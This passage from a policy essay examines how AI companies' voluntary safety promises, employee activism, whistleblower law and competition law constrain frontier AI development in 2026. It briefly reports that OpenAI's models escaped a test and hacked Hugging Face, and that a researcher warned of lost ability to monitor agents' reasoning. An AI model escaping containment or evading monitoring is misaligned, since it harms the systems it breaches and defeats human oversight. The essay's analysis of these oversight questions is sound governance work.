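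Some of the eight may have published a framework since, but there is little sign that the Chinese companies had done so by mid-2026, when Zhang and colleagues were still urging China's regulators to make developers adopt one. The breach mattered less at Inflection, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed, and at 01.AI, which later gave up training the largest models. Mistral has since signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires a framework, though not necessarily a public one.

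xAI kept the promise late. It published a draft framework on the day of the deadline, in February 2025, and said it would finish it within three months, but the final version came out in August. Google published its framework on time, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. Google described the first version as experimental, although the public could already use it. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The dispute was partly about what counts as releasing a model, which the commitments should have defined.

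A published framework can also be weak. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. The companies had never promised to meet those criteria, so the low scores show how little the Seoul commitments required, not that companies broke them.

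### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any joint promise required such a framework. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Anthropic made this promise alone, but the policy also became its way of meeting the Seoul requirement to say when it would stop.

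Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause on its own. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could implement the strictest security measures alone.

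The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish goals for its safety work and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The company would still consider delaying a model if it believed it was leading the AI race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the greater openness but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. Other critics objected that Anthropic had dropped the promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. Anthropic knew when it made the promise in 2023 that its rivals might not stop. If competition justified abandoning the commitment, the commitment had never offered the public much protection.

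Anthropic's explanation fits a frightened firm that would slow down if it could trust its rivals to do the same, as does Amodei's September 2026 appeal for companies to pace themselves together. But a free-rider would have made the same change and could have given the same reasons, so the decision tells us little about Anthropic's motives. It is better evidence that a company will struggle to keep a burdensome promise alone, even when its founders left a competitor partly over safety.

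OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly what it was doing. Such a clause makes sense for a company that fears rivals will take advantage of its caution. But if every company adopted it, they could all lower their standards after a single careless release.

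Both companies announced their changes, and neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments barred companies from revising their own frameworks. It is harder to say whether Anthropic still honours the Seoul promise not to develop a model if it cannot keep the risks below an intolerable level, because each company sets that level itself and can comply by changing it.

### Promises too vague to break

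Under the 2023 commitments, companies agreed to empower their trust and safety teams and to advance research on AI safety. A company with one safety researcher could claim to be keeping these promises. The chemical industry's promise of "ongoing reduction" in waste was vague in the same way.

The 2026 accord requires companies to have "robust" controls and to fix problems promptly. The Cato Institute asks who would decide whether a company's controls were robust, and whether a favourable audit would protect it from legal action. Companies had reason to leave such questions open, because nobody yet knows the best way to control models more capable than today's, and a precise rule might soon be out of date. But they could have been specific about the procedure, for example by agreeing how long an auditor should have with a model before its release.

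Wang and colleagues recommend that promises state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest fitting each promise to the kind of company making it, and having companies report publicly on their progress, perhaps after six months. The accord only partly meets the first recommendation, because anyone could tell if a company had no auditor, but not if one of its controls was weak. It gives all its signatories the same four duties, even though one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips.

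### Can the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not need to show that the company meant to deceive.

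The government can take action against a company that falsely claims to follow its industry's own rules. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges over tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, including a charge that it had falsely claimed to follow a code of conduct for online advertisers. The FTC has also taken action against many companies that falsely claimed to belong to international schemes for protecting personal data. In these cases the government could act on a voluntary code only after a company told the public that it complied.

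The same reasoning could apply to AI. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models, the FTC would have a strong case, because the claim would be specific and a bank choosing a model might well rely on it. The FTC would have a weaker case against a company that promised "robust" controls and fell short, since the company could call robustness a matter of opinion. A promise made only at a White House ceremony would also be harder for the FTC to use than one the company repeated in its advertising.

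In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had already collected from customers. A company that announces a change before acting on it has a stronger defence. Anthropic's revision of its policy would therefore be hard to attack as deception, unless Anthropic had kept telling customers that the old promise still applied.

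The penalties for a first offence are also limited. The FTC usually begins by obtaining an order that forbids the company to repeat the deception, and can seek heavy fines if the company breaks it. Google's 2012 fine was for breaking an order from the previous year, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier order. The first order might come too late to matter if a company is competing for a very large reward.

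Liability for deception can also discourage companies from making good promises. A precise commitment gives the FTC something to enforce, while a company runs very little risk by promising to be responsible and none by promising nothing. Lawyers are therefore likely to advise their clients to make vague promises or none. The law on deception does not protect the public from a dangerous model if the company described it honestly.

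The FTC's leaders would also have to be willing to act. The Cato Institute thinks the accord could give the agency a basis for enforcement, but worries that it sets no limits on how the government would use that power. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, as agencies that could deal with misuse.

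State law can enforce safety frameworks more directly. Zhang and colleagues explain that since January 2026, California has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state can fine violators without having to show that they misled a customer. Developers may revise their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and give their reasons. The law makes part of the Seoul promise a legal duty, but only for large frontier developers, and it lets them choose most of their own thresholds.

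### How far the September 2026 accord has got

In early December 2026, no company had yet reached a deadline under the accord. The accord set no dates, and the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force more than two months later, on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an auditor, and to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, which is also the target date for the board committees' reviews.

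Some of this may require little change. OpenAI, for example, already had a board committee on safety and security, which it made independent of management in 2024. Hiring an outside auditor could be a bigger step, depending on how much the auditor sees. The companies must choose their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work before the standard is settled.

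LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but reports that the consequences of missing one are unknown. The accord leaves room for a stricter arrangement later. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The first evidence of compliance will be whether six companies announce a team, an auditor and a plan by the end of the year. Evidence about whether the controls work will take longer, and the public will see it only if the companies release it.

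## Can AI researchers and engineers bind the firms that employ them?

An AI company's own researchers will usually know before any auditor whether the company tested a model properly. If they belonged to a strong profession, they might be able to stop the company from releasing a model that failed its tests. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch knew it was dangerous but lacked the power to stop it, and AI researchers are in much the same position.

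### Is AI development a profession?

Mittelstadt (2019) compared AI development with medicine in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* and concluded that AI development was not a profession. By then, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of them close to the principles of medical ethics. He thought such principles worked in medicine because doctors also had things that AI developers lacked.

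Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, while most AI developers work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of defining what makes a good doctor, and doctors have rewritten its standards after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code on human experiments, for example, followed the crimes of Nazi doctors. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines with different traditions.

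Developers who agree on a principle must also work out how to apply it. Doctors can get help with this from hospital ethics committees and past cases, but a developer whose employer promises "fairness" may have to decide alone what it means. A negligent developer, unlike a negligent doctor, seldom risks being sued or losing the right to practise. When a large team builds an AI system, it is also hard to trace a failure to one person.

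Elizabeth Seger argued in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) that principles can still shape the culture in which developers work, even if nobody can turn them directly into rules. Her argument resembles Durkheim's hope for occupational groups and has the same weakness, because a shared culture can also be reckless.

The comparison may also overstate how well medicine regulates itself. American doctors had everything on Mittelstadt's list, yet state boards took no action against more than half of the doctors whose hospitals had restricted them. Mittelstadt conceded that medical ethics had not been a complete success.

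Mittelstadt's description also fits frontier AI less well than it fits AI as a whole. He had in mind uses ranging from insurance to criminal sentencing, whereas researchers at the frontier firms build similar systems and worry about many of the same accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident like that could give researchers some of the common history that he found missing, though it would not give them a way to discipline anyone.

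### What the existing codes require

Two large societies already have codes of ethics that apply to AI work. The ACM has more than 100,000 members, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has more than 400,000. Under the ACM's 2018 code, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems and report any signs of danger. If leaders do not act, members may need to blow the whistle. IEEE members promise to put public safety first and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public.

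These duties would suit an AI researcher, but the societies can enforce them only against people who choose to join. Both societies can expel a member who breaks their code, though Mittelstadt points out that an expelled member can keep working because the job requires no licence. In the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, reading the ACM code made no measurable difference to developers' choices.

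The societies have little else to withhold. In Olson's example, university teachers had a weak association partly because other bodies ran the journals and conferences. Similarly, neither the ACM nor the IEEE runs NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences.

ACM members must also keep their employers' secrets. They may reveal evidence that someone has broken the law or the code, but only to "appropriate authorities". It is unclear whether an outside evaluator would count as one, and a friend at a rival company probably would not.

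### Letters and refusals

Without a profession to act for them, staff have tried to influence their employers directly. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

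The signatories came from nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* but pointed out that its signatories wanted preparation for a slowdown rather than an immediate one. This allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign it, but also meant that it committed no company to anything.

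The letter may still have helped firms that were afraid to slow down alone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A company that would slow down if its rivals did could now see that the rivals' senior scientists had the same worry. But someone who planned to free-ride on other firms' restraint could have signed just as easily.

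In April, about 600 Google employees petitioned the company to avoid classified military work, but it signed a classified deal with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign one, and he resigned in June, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Google has said its agreements include conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

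In 2018, several thousand Google employees successfully petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but staff could not stop it from dropping that promise in 2025.

Refusing to work puts more direct pressure on an employer. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that nine Google engineers had declined to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive government contracts, and that Google postponed it. In 2026, the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, DeepMind research engineer Sofia Liguori began a "personal sick-out", using sick leave and holiday to stop working, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. But her job was to help electricity grids run more efficiently, so her absence did not delay any military work. She later concluded that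 staff should have gone on strike.

Employees who protest also risk losing their jobs. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Employees can refuse work collectively through a union. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's London office voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with them. The vote covered only existing members. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that stage.

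The DeepMind staff wanted Google to restore its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that they were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work on major improvements to products such as Gemini.

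CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) announced that Google had refused to recognise the union voluntarily but had agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. If such talks fail, a union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to impose recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). By 1 December, the office was preparing for a ballot. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that the union would represent 1,200 employees if more people voted for it than against it.

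Even winning recognition might not give staff a say over the company's customers or the release of a model. When British authorities impose recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and DeepMind maintains that negotiations cannot go further. Google could agree to discuss more, but staff would have to persuade it. British law also protects strikers mainly when a dispute concerns their own terms and duties, so a strike for the right to refuse projects would have stronger legal protection than a strike against a military contract.

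A union at one company also does not stop rival companies from doing the work its members refuse. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American AI staff worry more about human extinction than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union movement in the United States. Only about 3.7 per cent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with roughly 10 per cent of workers in other jobs.

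### Resigning and speaking out

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Staff at several companies then urged their executives to pause, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Four days later, Amodei published his call for AI companies to slow down. The timing suggests that staff pressure mattered, but Amodei had already signed the July letter and may have intended to write the essay anyway.

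Resignations at DeepMind had a clearer effect, though on a smaller matter. Some researchers' contracts barred them for life from criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, objected to the clause through a formal internal disclosure in September, and says nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work. On 21 October he published the clause, and Liguori, who had also resigned, told the BBC about it.

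Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google also removed the lifelong restriction from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law already overrides contracts that stop workers from making certain public-interest disclosures, but one employee feared that the clause would still intimidate colleagues. Publicity had worked quickly, unlike a private complaint. But Google lost little by giving up the clause, and the resignations did not end its military contracts.

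### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the non-profit evaluator, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Korbak, OpenAI said it objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

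Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'*, 2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied doing. He had been doing "cross-company work" on keeping AI models open to monitoring. The three researchers wrote in a letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

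OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said an investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in their letter. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said it was completing contracts with outside assessors, and agreed with the researchers that keeping models open to monitoring required an industry-wide commitment.

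Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. OpenAI both investigated its researchers and decided the outcome, whereas a separate tribunal hears the case when the General Medical Council accuses a British doctor of serious misconduct.

The dispute matters for any joint safety agreement, because companies cannot check one another's promises unless their staff talk to evaluators and to people at other firms, and those conversations may touch on something an employer considers secret. A profession can recognise a duty to colleagues outside the firm and define the limits of that duty in advance, but these researchers had only their employer's policies to guide them. An association of AI firms could agree on what staff may share and appoint an independent panel to hear disputes.

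### Why staff have leverage, and why it may not last

AI firms listen to their researchers partly because they would struggle to replace them. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is so worried about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. Employees can also overturn a board's decision. OpenAI's staff did so in November 2023, when their revolt brought Sam Altman back as chief executive within days, but they were not enforcing a safety rule.

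Researchers can often move to a competitor, especially in California, where courts refuse to enforce most contracts that forbid it. British courts are more willing to enforce them, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had used such contracts to keep some staff from joining rivals for up to a year.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when unhappy members can leave, an organisation may lose the people most likely to press for improvement. By May 2024, eight people known for their safety concerns had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They warned the public by leaving, but fewer people remained inside to object.

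Staff also know things that outsiders do not, but confidentiality terms limit how they can use that knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity in the company so that he could criticise it. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, which may give staff even more to lose by speaking out or slowing down.

Automation could weaken staff more than any contract could. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable. If AI systems do most of the research, a strike will disrupt the company less, and fewer people will know enough to report a problem.

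Employees whose job is to prevent harm may have little authority. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees generally could not order changes to a product, and made more progress when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality. The study did not focus on frontier safety teams, but the finding suggests that outside rules can strengthen employees who already want their company to take more care.

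### What California protects

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Katyal argued for protecting whistleblowers because companies can use trade secrecy to keep outsiders from examining their algorithms. California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, also gives some of their employees whistleblower protections.

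Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that the company has violated it, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The same protection applies to reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report.

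Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

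The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists, other companies or a private evaluator such as METR. Even if the OpenAI researchers' account is correct, the law would not have protected their conversations with outside safety groups. It might protect Korbak's warnings inside the company, but a court would have to decide whether a gradual loss of monitoring was a specific enough danger.

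### Would a licence help?

Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with those who build systems such as facial recognition for the police. He found it odd that governments license many professionals but not the people who build machines to replace those professionals' judgement.

A licence would give engineers something to lose that their employer did not control. It could also give a refusal legal force. When Allan McDonald refused to approve the Challenger launch, a manager at his employer, Thiokol, signed the form instead. If the law had required a licensed engineer's signature, Thiokol would have had to find one willing to sign. It might have found one among its managers, so the licensing body would also have had to be willing to discipline that person.

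American attempts to license software engineers have had little success. Texas began licensing them in 1998, but the ACM opposed licensing because it thought the field was not ready and a licence would not make software more reliable. A national licensing exam opened in 2013 and closed in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most employers did not ask for the licence, so few engineers had a reason to get one.

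Licensing would be harder still in AI. No single body trains or admits AI researchers, who may have studied physics or mathematics, or had no formal training. Examiners would need an agreed standard for a safe release, which does not yet exist. Companies could also move work abroad, or lobby for an exemption like the one most American states give to engineers employed by manufacturers. Even if a government overcame these problems, licensing might keep out capable people and raise the pay of those admitted.

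A narrower scheme would avoid some of this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines and licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls, but not everyone who designs or maintains the reactor. An AI regulator could likewise license only the few people at each company who approve large training runs or model releases. It could test them on the company's own safety procedures while broader standards developed.

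Licence holders would still be senior employees, probably with valuable shares in the company. The regulator would need to hear directly from them when they refused to approve a model, and to stop the company from replacing them with someone more agreeable.

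## Does competition law let rival AI firms agree on safety?

Employees of one AI company can't stop its rivals from releasing a dangerous model, but the companies could agree to withhold such models. In the United States, that agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it applies to associations of individuals as well as of firms.

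### Why a good purpose may not be enough

Suppose three AI companies each charge $20 a month, and each could release a better model in January. If they agree to wait until April, a customer pays $60 for three more months of the old model. Without the agreement, at least one company would probably release its new model in January to win customers from the others. The customer loses the benefit of that competition even if the companies spend the three months on testing.

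American courts judge agreements between rivals in one of two ways. Some, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", meaning the court will not consider justifications. For most others, judges apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a bare agreement among rivals to limit output is illegal per se, and a court could see a joint slowdown in AI as such an agreement. The law firm thinks a court would take a very different view of companies that invested jointly in safety research but set their timetables independently.

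An agreement to shut out a competitor can be illegal too. If the leading AI firms persuaded cloud-computing companies not to serve a developer that skipped a safety test, that developer might have to close, leaving customers with one fewer company to choose from.

Customers who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss. If 10 million subscribers each lost $10, the companies would owe $300 million, and a court could make any one of them pay the whole sum.

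In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that the professions have no general exemption from competition law, contrary to what their associations had believed. A couple buying a house needed a lawyer to check the seller's title. They wrote to 36 lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less than the local bar association's minimum fee. The state bar could discipline lawyers who regularly undercut that fee. The Court held that this arrangement was price-fixing.

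Three years later, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Court rejected a defence based on safety. The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. Without deciding whether this was true, the Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so the society could not rely on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". An association may defend a rule by arguing that it makes competition work better, but not by arguing that reducing competition makes the public safer.

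AI companies could argue that testing gives customers a more reliable product, which judges can weigh under the rule of reason. But the main reason for slowing down is to protect everyone, including people who never use the product. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects comments from unnamed antitrust experts for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. One contributor argues that the engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing this wider protection against lost competition. Several others think the rule of reason can already accommodate legitimate cooperation. Neither side can be sure, because the Supreme Court has never ruled on an agreement to delay a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

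### From sharing a warning to punishing a member

The risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

| What the firms do | AI example | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety information | Warn one another about a new jailbreak | Low, if they leave out prices, plans and release dates |
| Set a technical standard | Agree how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Usually modest, but higher if some firms control the process or everyone must comply |
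| Agree to slow down | Limit the computing power that each firm uses for training | High |
| Punish a member | Cut off a firm that breaks the limit from cloud computing | Highest, if the firm cannot compete without it |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce competition law, said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing information about flaws in AI systems, though it does not settle whether firms may discuss release dates or the pace of development. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share warnings therefore carries fairly little antitrust risk. But a company that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's abilities also tells them what it may soon sell.

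Setting a standard is riskier because it can determine which products customers buy. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the society wrote a widely adopted safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer of such devices sat on the society's boiler committee and helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The committee's chairman prepared a reply that implied time-delay devices were unsafe, and the manufacturer's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers from buying its device. The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though it had not approved their scheme or gained from it.

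*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel-pipe makers feared the competition, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Competitors may jointly lobby a government for a law that hurts their rivals, and the steel companies argued that this freedom covered them because many governments adopted the code. The Court disagreed because people with a financial interest in the result had set the standard.

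Neither case makes it illegal for an industry to write safety standards, but both show why an AI standards body would need to control who votes and who speaks for it. *The “Safety” Cartel*, on the commentary site aicentral, observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether a competitor's model can pass it. For example, a test that required months of work by a large safety staff could exclude a small developer whose model was no more dangerous than its competitors' models.

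Congress gave standards bodies some protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge a body's work on standards under the rule of reason. If the body also notifies the Justice Department and the FTC in time, it owes only the actual loss when it loses a lawsuit, which in the earlier example would be $100 million instead of $300 million. To qualify, it must have an open process, a balance of interests, a way to appeal and decisions by consensus. The statute does not cover price-fixing or protect the companies that take part. It might therefore protect the standards authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning, if other interests had enough say in it, but not the three companies.

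An agreement among AI firms not to release any model that fails a particular test is both a technical standard and an agreement to delay. A court would probably treat a specific test that any firm could pass more leniently than a shared limit on training, because firms could still compete to pass the test first. If they also agreed on a release date, they would lose much of that defence.

An association can sometimes legally punish a member. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply shop without a hearing. The Supreme Court said this would be illegal per se only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. This makes it harder for an association to use expulsion to enforce a burdensome commitment. The threat deters a firm only if membership is valuable, but the more a firm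 needs membership to compete, the more likely its expulsion is to be illegal.

Competition law can apply to a professional board even when the board is a state agency. North Carolina's dental board was one, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices charged by people who whitened teeth without a dental licence. The board sent at least 47 letters telling these people to stop and warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. State officials must review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to change or veto them.

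### The European Union's rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for making such an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. All three companies had the technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on this. AI companies could misuse a common safety standard in the same way, by agreeing to do no more than it requires.

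Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard will normally be lawful if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access to the standard is on fair terms. A binding promise to slow down would fail the condition that nobody has to comply, so the companies would need an exemption under Article 101. They would have to show that the agreement brought real benefits, that consumers received a fair share, that each restriction was indispensable, and that some competition remained.

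Europe may be more receptive than the United States to an argument about catastrophe. The EU's guidelines allow companies to count benefits to society if the people who benefit are largely the same customers harmed by the agreement. Their example is drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel but also breathe cleaner air. Likewise, the people protected by an AI slowdown would include AI subscribers. But the guidelines discuss these benefits under environmental and social sustainability, and companies would still have to prove that the danger was real and that a less restrictive agreement would not work. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition itself reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

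### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a joint slowdown in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), before the companies called for one. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some research and tells the other developers, who pause related work. They analyse the danger, add safeguards and resume only when the safeguards meet an agreed threshold.

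Alaga and Schuett described four versions and named competition law as one of the main obstacles.

1. Each developer pauses voluntarily, under pressure from the public. This carries the least risk, because a company that decides alone to delay a product has made no agreement.
2. The developers sign an agreement to pause. A plaintiff would then have written proof that rivals had agreed to hold back.
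3. All the developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails. An independent auditor makes the pause look less like a cartel and can keep each firm's secrets from the others, but the agreement is still among competitors.
4. The government requires developers to test and pause. They would then be obeying a law rather than an agreement with each other.

Competition law thus favours the first and last versions. But the first gives a worried firm little assurance that its rivals will pause too, and the last needs a willing government.

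### The position in 2026

Dario Amodei recognised the problem in September 2026, when he called on companies to slow down and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

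Three days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which left paying customers with less value. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They argue that his request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk.

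The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Companies are allowed to praise the same idea if each then decides for itself what to do, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could cite the products they launched in the following weeks as evidence that they had not agreed to slow down. But the lawsuit shows that reassurance from officials is not enough to protect companies, because customers can sue even if the government does not.

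Officials were sceptical of an exemption but open to cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one and compared them to digging a moat against new competitors. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, thought existing law was sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it.

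Stanley Woodward, who now heads that division, said in September that the department was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier company with a concern, but none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. His division was also watching for collusion. In April, a journalist asked his predecessor, Omeed Assefi, about AI companies' joint effort to stop Chinese firms from copying their models, and Assefi said the division monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

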